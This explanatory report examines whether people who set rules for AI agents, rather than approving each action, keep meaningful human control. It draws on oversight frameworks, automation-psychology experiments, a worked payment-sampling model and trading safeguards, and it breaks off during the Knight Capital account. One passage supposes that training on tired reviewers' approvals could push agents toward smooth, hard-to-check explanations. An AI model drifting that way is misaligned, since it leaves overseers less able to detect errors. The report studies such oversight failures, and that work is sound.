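# Human control of AI decisions when people set the rules and no longer carry out the work

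## The claim that people can control AI decisions by governing them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out itself. It can update a database, pay a supplier or send an email before anyone has reviewed the action. Most of the agents that companies now deploy run on large language models, but organisations had long before handed decisions to simpler automated systems in fields such as share trading, welfare administration and aviation. Handing over decisions moves people from the execution layer, where individual decisions (one payment, one trade, one command) are made and carried out, to a governance layer, where they set goals, limits and policies, review aggregate results, and change or stop the system. Consultants, regulators, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether people who work only in the governance layer still control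 what happens in the execution layer.

Writers describe people's roles by their relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In a hypothetical company whose AI agent pays suppliers' invoices, a clerk who must approve each payment before it goes out is in the loop. A clerk who watches the payments or answers the agent's queries, and can step in at any point, is on the loop. A finance director who decides which invoices the agent may pay and up to what amount, and who reads weekly totals and a sample of past payments, is over the loop, or "above the loop" in some consultancies' wording. Real deployments mix these positions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out four levels, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit afterwards.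 At the levels in between, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, or only at critical ones such as a payment above a set amount.

### The case for governing from above

McKinsey's *The agentic organization* describes companies where agents run whole processes, such as onboarding a customer or closing the books, and people mostly supervise them. It reports that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 specialised agents. In such a company, compliance officers no longer review work line by line. They define policies, monitor outliers and adjust how much human involvement each process gets. Other agents do some of the checking by challenging outputs or enforcing policy, but people keep final accountability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect control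 to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

The supporters' most immediate reason is that agents make decisions faster and in greater numbers than people can read them. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and McKinsey warns that too much oversight would slow agents to human speed. Engineers have long faced the same problem. Manheim and Homewood point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a car's fuel injection runs too quickly for anyone to supervise each pulse, so designers define the limits beforehand and the control system enforces them. But the argument treats two different situations as one. Nobody could approve fuel injections one by one at any price, whereas a company could hire enough people to approve every invoice. If it prefers not to, the obstacle is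 cost, which is a respectable reason for reviewing less but does not make review impossible.

Supporters also argue that changing a rule can correct many decisions at once. A director who changes a payment rule corrects every later payment of that kind, while a clerk who rejects a faulty payment corrects only that one. Rules built into the software also apply to everyone who uses it. IMDA recommends blocking a forbidden tool in the system itself rather than telling the agent not to use it, partly because users write such instructions inconsistently. But a mistaken rule affects every payment it covers, and nobody can correct it until someone notices the mistake.

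There is also precedent for this kind of control, since boards and managers have long answered for work they do not do themselves. A large bank's directors set lending policy without approving individual mortgages, and people still consider the bank under control. IMDA similarly makes boards and executives responsible for setting the goals for agents, defining their permitted uses and limits on data access, and deciding how problems escalate.

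Manheim and Homewood give a reason to doubt this precedent. They draw on research into company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who distinguish control, the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, from oversight, which means watching what others do. They read this research as showing that boards cannot carry out control, monitoring and oversight all together. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs. They class review after the fact and everything at the policy level as oversight, and they argue that oversight prevents a failure only when it triggers some control. By these definitions, the finance director controls payments through the limits that the software enforces and only oversees the rest. The comparison with a bank is also weak because bank directors delegate to loan officers, who can lose their jobs over a reckless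 loan. An AI agent in the loan officer's place has no job to lose, so someone else must be accountable for the loan.

A few supporters doubt that human review was worth much to begin with. In *Who's really in charge?* (2026), the business school Esade's account of a panel in Barcelona, OrbioAI founder Sergi Bastardas suggests that people may overestimate human judgment and that AI systems can be more consistent and easier to trace. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the point is serious, and this report returns to it below when discussing the question of a baseline.

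McKinsey offers little evidence about control. Its staffing figure comes from its consulting experience, and it sells advice on making the change. It reports savings, including up to 50% less time and effort at a bank where people oversee agents that modernise old software, but does not report how many errors the supervisors caught or missed. One of its examples also describes a different arrangement. In McKinsey's podcast episode *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn’t—yet*, the senior partner Alexis Krivkovich explains "above the loop" with a redesigned process at the American Arbitration Association. Agents build the timeline of a case, review the facts, weigh both sides and reach a summary decision, and a person then considers whether they agree with it. That person is still in the loop, judging each case with better preparation than before, so success there would be weak evidence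 that five people can supervise a hundred agents.

### Three objections

People who no longer do a job lose track of it. Researchers in aviation and industrial control call this a loss of situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". A director who reads weekly totals sees less than a clerk who reads invoices, and cannot tell from a total that ten payments went to a fraudster's account. Xavier Domingo i Albin, of the technology centre Eurecat, asked the Esade panel how anyone would detect an error once hundreds of agents were cooperating. Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. The loss may also grow over the years, because people acquire judgment by doing the work that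 agents now take over. When her interviewer asked how junior staff would learn to supervise, McKinsey's Krivkovich called it "the billion-dollar question".

Finding a fault helps only if someone can still act on it. A person who approves a payment beforehand can stop it, but by the time someone reviews a sample on Friday, they can only try to get the money back. How much the delay matters depends on the decision. Manheim and Homewood give fraudulent bank transactions as an example where review after the fact works, because banks can reverse some of them if they discover them in time. IMDA is more cautious. It counts payments as irreversible, along with permanent deletions and sent messages, and advises human approval before any of them. A person on the loop has a stop button to use while the agent works, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an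 error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They would expand an agent's powers only where there is evidence that, among other things, failures come to light and recovery is safe.

The last objection is that blame is hard to assign when several people each hold part of a decision. One team writes the agent's instructions, another chooses the model, an executive approves the use and a supervisor watches a hundred agents at once. Supporters concede the danger. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* imagines one manager with a small team orchestrating hundreds of agents, and warns that without explicit lines of accountability nobody will know, after a failure, who should build the lessons into the workflow. The firm proposes naming who is accountable. Where agents merely assist, the user answers for the output, and whoever builds or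 tunes the agent answers for its accuracy and guardrails. Where agents lead, McKinsey expects these two lines of accountability to merge. Naming people makes it clear whom to ask after a failure, but the person named may have had no way to know about the problem or act on it.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons, and many of them endorsed the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

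Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their account of control from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action, in the sense that makes them responsible for it, when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but cannot, acts from a mechanism that doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive one condition for control from each of the two requirements.

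Tracking is the condition that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record does not establish tracking, because the test is whether the system would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. The two philosophers take this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Researchers then found that it was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore differs from the engineer's usual idea of control as a causal link between controller and machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which behaviour varies with the controller's reasons and goals.

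The hypothetical payments agent can fail in the same way. The director's reason for paying an invoice is that the company owes that sum to that supplier, but suppose the agent pays whenever the supplier's name and the order number match the company's records. For months, every invoice that matches is also a real debt, so every payment is right. Then a fraudster sends a genuine-looking invoice with new bank details, and the agent pays it because it was tracking the match and not the debt. If the director instead decides to withhold money from a supplier in a dispute and enters that decision as a rule, and payments to the supplier stop the same afternoon, the agent does track her reasons, even though she handles no payments herself.

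The tracing condition requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system and who meets two requirements. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a system can fail this condition even when no one has bad intentions. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that they answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same thing can happen in a finance department. The engineer who set up the payments agent knows that it does not compare bank details but assumes that finance does. The director knows that she answers for payments but believes that the software checks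 the details. The payment to the fraudster traces back to neither of them, because each meets only one of the two requirements.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, control does not require closeness in time or space, and the reasons that a system tracks may belong to a designer or a legislator instead of the operator. A director over the loop can therefore have meaningful control in principle, as supporters claim. The conditions are demanding, because somebody must understand the system well and the system must respond to reasons across circumstances that nobody has tried out. The account also does not settle whose reasons count when, for example, the director wants to pay late to conserve cash and the suppliers want their money on time. Control does not guarantee good conduct either. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and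 is culpable because they are satisfied.

When tracing fails, people still tend to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Elish, uses its title term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems. They pulled the nose up into a stall and never recovered. The official report cited the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news coverage led with the pilots and mentioned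 only much lower down that Airbus already knew of the icing fault and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish does not call operators blameless, and she notes that the pattern did not hold when the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software and manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry preceded the headlines. The clerk who clicks "approve" all day and the supervisor whose name McKinsey would put beside hundreds of agents are equally at risk of becoming moral crumple zones.

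### Four tests and a baseline

Tracking and tracing set no limit on how long errors can continue before someone notices and intervenes. A payments agent could follow the director's reasons on 99.9% of invoices, and the director could be well informed and accept full responsibility for it, yet the remaining payments could go wrong for a month before she heard of them. Awareness and timely intervention must therefore be added to the philosophers' two conditions, giving four tests for any arrangement of people and machines.

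The awareness test covers whether a responsible person knows what the system is doing, and how long they take to learn that it has gone wrong. The time between the system's first wrong action and that discovery is the detection delay, which investigators can often measure. The timely intervention test is whether that person can stop or correct the system before the harm becomes permanent. The tracking test, described above, is whether the system's behaviour changes when the relevant reasons or facts change. The accountability test is whether the outcome can be traced to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it, and who had enough power over it to be blamed fairly. An arrangement can pass one test and fail another, as when a stop button works immediately but the person responsible doesn't know that the system has gone wrong.

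Whether governing from above preserves human control also depends on how much control people had before. The claim compares someone who governs the system with the people who used to approve each decision, and how much control those people had varies enormously. A lawyer who reads a contract for two hours before signing has a lot. Armed forces commonly require only that an operator be "in the kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that this requirement is too weak because the operator often has neither the time nor the information to judge, and the way the system presents the facts can tilt the decision. If someone who governs the system replaces such an operator, little control is lost, but only because the operator had little to begin with. Some scholars start from this point,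 among them Ben Green, who would have institutions answer for automated systems and stop relying on individual reviewers.

Organisations can check their own baseline. IMDA advises them to record how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how long each review takes. Few rejections and very short reviews may mean that people are approving by habit, or that the agent is good. To find out which, an organisation would need to add known errors to the proposals and see whether reviewers catch them. The baseline matters because the supporters' case will look too weak if a real director is compared with a clerk who never tires, and too strong if she is compared with one who approves everything.

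### An invented example with numbers

Let the company's agent pay 10,000 invoices a day and pay 0.1% of them wrongly, or ten a day. The director has her staff read a random share *s* of the payments afterwards. When a faulty payment lands in the sample, the reader recognises the fault with chance *d*. Each faulty payment therefore has the chance *s* × *d* of coming to light. Call the expected number of faulty payments, up to and including the first one caught, *E*. One faulty payment goes by in any case, and with chance 1 − *sd* nobody catches it and the count begins afresh, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *sd*)*E*, which gives

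*E* = 1/(*s* × *d*).

With a 2% sample and a reader who recognises half of the faults she sees, *E* is an average of 100 faulty payments, or ten days at ten a day. The wait varies widely by chance. In more than a third of cases the first hundred faulty payments all escape, and in about one case in twenty the wait exceeds 29 days. More careful reading has a limited effect because 98% of the payments never reach the reader. Even a perfect reader with the same sample would need five days on average.

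If clerks go back to checking every payment before it leaves, at one minute each, the job takes about 21 people working eight hours a day, where the sample took one person a little over three hours. Even if the clerks are tired and recognise only one fault in five, they notice the first after about five faulty payments, half a day after the faults begin. Sampling takes twenty times as long to detect a fault. The clerks also stop two of the ten faulty payments each day before any money moves, which the director's sample cannot do.

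The other 80% of bad payments go through, eight a day, until someone changes the rule. If the clerks can report the pattern and have the rule corrected at once, only about four bad payments get through. If they can only approve or reject payments, the errors continue and reach 104 by the end of the thirteenth day. The director expects 100 bad payments to get through before her first catch, but she can then correct the rule and stop the losses. Elish would expect the clerks to be blamed, because their names are on every payment they approved after a minute's look.

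Most companies would try to combine the two. Suppose that 100 invoices a day arrive with changed bank details, and that eight of the ten faulty payments are among them. The director sets a hard limit, which the software enforces, that no money goes to a new account until a person has approved it. The clerk now sees 80% of the faulty payments while reading 1% of the invoices, and with a modest workload she recognises half of the faults.

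| Arrangement (invented figures) | Invoices read per day | *s* × *d* | Faulty payments expected up to the first catch | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% random sample afterwards, *d* = 50% | 200 | 1% | 100 | 10 days |
| 2% random sample afterwards, *d* = 100% | 200 | 2% | 50 | 5 days |
| Approval of every payment, *d* = 20% | 10,000 | 20% | 5 | half a day |
| Approval of every payment, *d* = 80% | 10,000 | 80% | 1.25 | an eighth of a day |
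| Approval of new bank details only, *d* = 50% | 100 | 40% | 2.5 | a quarter of a day |

The arrangement in the last row is close to what IMDA recommends and is the supporters' best case. With a hundredth of the reading, it finds the trouble sooner than the tired clerks do and stops twice as many bad payments. But it depends on the director's guess about where the faults lie. If the agent instead starts paying some invoices twice to the usual account, for example, the clerk never sees it, so *s* is zero for that fault and the formula puts no limit on the time taken to find it. A random sample of the remaining payments would find it eventually, in about ten days if the faults came at the same rate and a reader could recognise half of them.

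## Experiments on operators who only monitor

The payments example assumed that each reader had a fixed chance of recognising a faulty invoice. Psychologists who study automation expect that chance to fall once people stop doing the work themselves. They have tested this on students, pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear power crews, and medical researchers have recently measured something similar in doctors.

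### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over demands more skill than ordinary running, because the process is usually already going wrong and needs unusual actions, but watching gives the operator no practice.

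Physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes the process swing above and below it. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the beginner and have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

To work out a response to a fault they have never seen, operators also need to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people gain this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and find it harder to recall the less they use it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30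 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to do that.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

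The last difficulty Bainbridge describes comes closest to the position of someone over the loop. A computer considers more factors than a person can and decides faster, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at what she calls a "meta-level", whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, since if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for rejecting a decision.

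Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. For failures that unfold within seconds, she would rely on an automatic response. If no reliable one existed and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she would not build the plant. She adds that the systems in which people intervene least often may need the most spending on operator training. She argues mostly from what psychologists knew about memory and attention, with few measurements of people who monitor for a living. Experiments can test her prediction that the more an automated system does, the worse people will perform when it stops.

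### When the automation stops

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris used a navigation task to test how people respond when automation fails. An expert system, software that applies a specialist's rules, helped participants to varying degrees and then failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Researchers call this slower and poorer response the out-of-the-loop problem.

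A single small experiment is weak evidence, so Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 of them in 2014. They were looking for a pattern that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall", meaning that more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails.

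The 2014 team divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system counted as more automated if it reached a later stage or did more within a stage. For each experiment, the team ranked the versions of the system by how much they automated and also by how well people did with them, and compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside,

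τ = (*C* − *D*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of pairs of versions, *C* the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders. With three versions there are three pairs, so if people did worse with each step up in automation, τ is −1. If they did better with each step, it is +1. The team then averaged τ across experiments.

| Measure, as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ |
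|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the prediction, but results varied between individual experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The method shows only how consistently results moved in one direction, because it counts all statistically significant drops equally, whatever their size. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

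The losses grew when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments compared systems on either side of that boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, so the average τ of −0.90 for that measure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The team suggests that people who choose their own actions stay aware of the situation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a compatible result. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they decided whether to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. An AI agent chooses actions and carries them out, so it is on the side of the boundary where the pooled experiments found larger losses.

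### Professionals in realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures with varying amounts of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and they handled failures no worse. The researchers concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. They had argued before that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so experiments on simple systems are a poor basis for predictions about complex ones.

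Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computerised system that helped crews carry out procedures, never did. The awareness measure covered whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

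The reply is right on the main point, because an experiment in which the automation keeps working does not test how people cope when it stops. But the simulator result is still relevant to organisations that use AI agents, since many of their problems will start outside the agent. For instance, a supplier may go bankrupt while the payments agent works as intended. If the nuclear result also applies to AI agents, supervisors with good automated support may handle such problems at least as well as before.

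In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Willems and Heiney (2002) tested 16 certified controllers with tools that predict conflicts between aircraft and let controllers try out new routes. The agency expected such tools to move controllers from directing aircraft moment by moment towards strategic control. More automation generally lowered situation awareness, though on some measures limited automation was worse than either none or full automation. Workload increased, and the controllers who handled flight data looked more at the new tool and less at the radar. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. Professionals can evidently do well with a working tool while knowing less about the traffic, so an organisation that looks only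 at its results may not notice that their awareness has fallen.

### Which skills fade

A simulator session of a few hours cannot show how years of supervising affect a person's skills, so Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a simulator, the pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which control movements to make, and then by hand with only the basic instruments.

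Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off, but the group still controlled the aircraft fairly well. During arrivals they missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot and 15% with the basic instruments, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when the researchers took away the computer that plans and follows the route. All 16 had once trained to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it. They missed 5 of 32 altitude targets, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also struggled to decide which navigational step came next, and to recognise failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

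About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time with only the basic instruments. Their performance on the mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study could not measure how much skill they had lost. But an experiment from 1971 found a similar split. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots still had most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. These losses matter more for someone who will govern a system, because that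 work depends heavily on judging what is abnormal and requires hardly any manual skill.

The evidence from medicine concerns an aid that leaves the doctor in charge. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. AI tools can point out suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. It compared unaided examinations of 1,443 patients at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

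According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or very serious. Differences in the patients' age and sex do not seem to explain the drop. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.73 for finding an adenoma after the tool arrived, and the researchers' adjusted figure is 0.69, a slightly larger drop. Once the centres had the tool, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, so the doctors did not simply keep the harder patients for unaided work.

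In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against blaming AI alone because something else may have changed at the centres in those months. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on the tool. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, presents their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy as reassuring. An aid's effect on skill may depend on how doctors use it, and the Polish comparison covers only a few months. If the drop is real, though, people can lose skill even while they still do most of the work themselves.

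### People who oversee AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "Oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent's repeated requests for approval tire people out. The paper cites a study of experienced software developers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and often work, but they miss cases where the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

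Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, including approvals. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training may favour confident, simplified explanations that are harder to scrutinise, and the next overseer then checks even less. They suggest this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

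Their slogan overstates their evidence. Some of the research they rely on, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, concerns people using AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent. The evidence mostly supports the claim that people lose skills they stop practising. A clerk who supervises the payments agent in the morning and processes invoices by hand in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

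That is close to one of their own remedies, having overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that it does not sway them. Software would handle checks that need no judgment, and agents would present related actions together for review. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, drop targets that reward fast approval, and not assign reviews to anyone who benefits from approval.

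They also recommend planting known errors, which in the payments example would measure *d*, the reader's chance of recognising a fault. If a reader catches 20 of 50 planted errors, *d* is about 40%, though with so few errors the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 54%. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce that risk by telling reviewers about the planted errors after each test. Mitchell and colleagues add that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

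They reject the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must permit. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and part of the support they offer is people's own accounts of struggling to pay attention. They partly accept that better explanations and logs would help, but they caution that explanations can be wrong or lead to too much trust, and that no interface removes the tiredness of a long session.

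Mitchell and colleagues dispute the more ambitious objection that better-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on people's preferences still depends on the judgment of people who may have stopped looking closely. They would still let organisations specify what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. This moves part of the overseer's job into the governance layer.

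### From monitoring a process to setting its rules

Most participants in these studies watched a single process or used an aid on one case at a time. A finance director over the loop does neither. She never has to take over a payment halfway through, so it doesn't matter if she has become slow at entering invoices or doesn't know which one the agent is reading. The half-hour limit on attention doesn't directly apply to her either, because she isn't watching a screen for an alarm.

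It may still affect the person who reads her sample, who sees a faulty invoice only about once every five days and so gets very little practice, while the clerk who approves changed bank details sees eight faults a day. Having people check where faults are common may therefore also help them stay good at recognising faults.

The director avoids the takeover problem only if the company can stop the agent safely. Bainbridge separates processes that can shut down simply and cheaply from those that must stay under control, such as an aircraft in flight. A company can usually suspend payments for a day and pay some late fees. A hospital or a power network cannot simply stop, so someone there must be able to run the work by hand. If that person has spent years only monitoring, everything Bainbridge wrote about takeovers applies to them, however well the policy-setters do their jobs.

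Knowledge of the work matters as much to the director as to any operator, because she has to recognise a bad rule, ideally before it takes effect. The matching rule that let the fraudster's invoice through looks reasonable to someone who has never processed invoices, but a former clerk would ask about the bank details. Casner's pilots had the most difficulty with similar mental work, keeping track of a situation and noticing that something was wrong, although flying is very different from writing payment rules.

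The formula from the payments example shows that forgetting a kind of fraud is more dangerous than becoming somewhat worse at recognising faults. If the sample reader's chance of recognising a fault fell by 21%, the relative drop in the Polish study, the expected wait for the first catch would rise from 10 days to 12.7, which most companies could tolerate. But if nobody remembers that a certain kind of fraud exists, *d* is zero for that fraud, and a larger sample will not help. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure, as Bainbridge noticed, by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. A payments agent that recovered each overpayment by underpaying the same supplier the next week could keep the director's monthly totals looking normal for a long time.

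Her "impossible task" is easier in some jobs than in others. The director can judge the agent's payments without being better at the work than the agent, because contracts and delivery records show what the company owed. A manager whose agent chooses which job applicants to interview has no such record, since nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. That manager depends much more on their own judgment of applicants, which may weaken with disuse.

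To test the transfer directly, researchers could give two groups authority over the same agent's rules, one that had recently done the work and one that had not. They could then introduce a faulty rule and compare how long each group took to notice it. To test Bainbridge's worry about later generations, the second group would have to be people who had never done the work, because managers who learned it before the agents arrived may keep recognising bad rules for years.

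## Automated trading: limits set in advance and the Knight Capital loss

Stockbrokers stopped approving every decision long before companies had AI agents. When an investor asks a broker to sell a million shares, software divides this "parent" order into many smaller "child" orders and decides when, where and at what price to send each one. It can send hundreds a second, so nobody reads them first. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception. When algorithmic trading goes wrong, regulators often publish a minute-by-minute account, which can be used to measure how long people took to notice and act.

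### How a firm controls orders that nobody reads

A trading firm relies most on hard pre-trade limits, which software checks before an order leaves the firm. A price collar rejects an order to buy far above the market price, and a size limit rejects an order for an unusually large number or value of shares. An exposure limit adds each new order to the firm's existing positions and rejects it if the total would exceed a set amount. Exposure limits are necessary because thousands of small orders can ruin a firm just as one enormous order can. Regulators use the term "hard block" for a limit that traders cannot override and "soft block" for a warning that they can.

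Staff also watch positions and alerts while the market is open. If something looks wrong, they can use a kill switch, which cancels every order that has not yet gone through. It cannot undo completed trades, so its value depends on how early someone uses it. Because a software change can alter thousands of later orders, firms have someone approve changes before they go live.

The main US requirements are in Rule 15c3-5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The EU sets its own in technical standards under MiFID II, its main law on investment markets. Britain kept those standards when it left the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the UK version as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

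| Control | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | MiFID II standards (EU and UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, exceed price or size limits, or look like duplicates | Price collars; maximum order values, volumes and message numbers; risk limits; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions |
| Live monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
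| Kill switch | No explicit requirement | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Sign-off on software | No explicit requirement, but the chief executive certifies the controls every year | A person chosen by senior management authorises each new algorithm or substantial update, and the firm records who made and approved each material change |

The American rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit a broker's exposure but leaves most of the details to the broker. The European standards name specific mechanisms, including a kill switch, which ESMA (2017) considers essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected. This difference will probably last, since the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists only conforming amendments to Rule 15c3-5 in the SEC's June 2026 proposal to remove other trading rules.

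### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Rule 15c3-5 had applied to it for a year when its order router, the software that sent child orders to exchanges, went out of control. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble began with Power Peg, a router function that Knight had used until 2003. It counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that, if activated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was full. Knight left the code on its servers. An executive could not have known about the misplaced counter, but could have required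 staff to delete unused code or retest it after changes.

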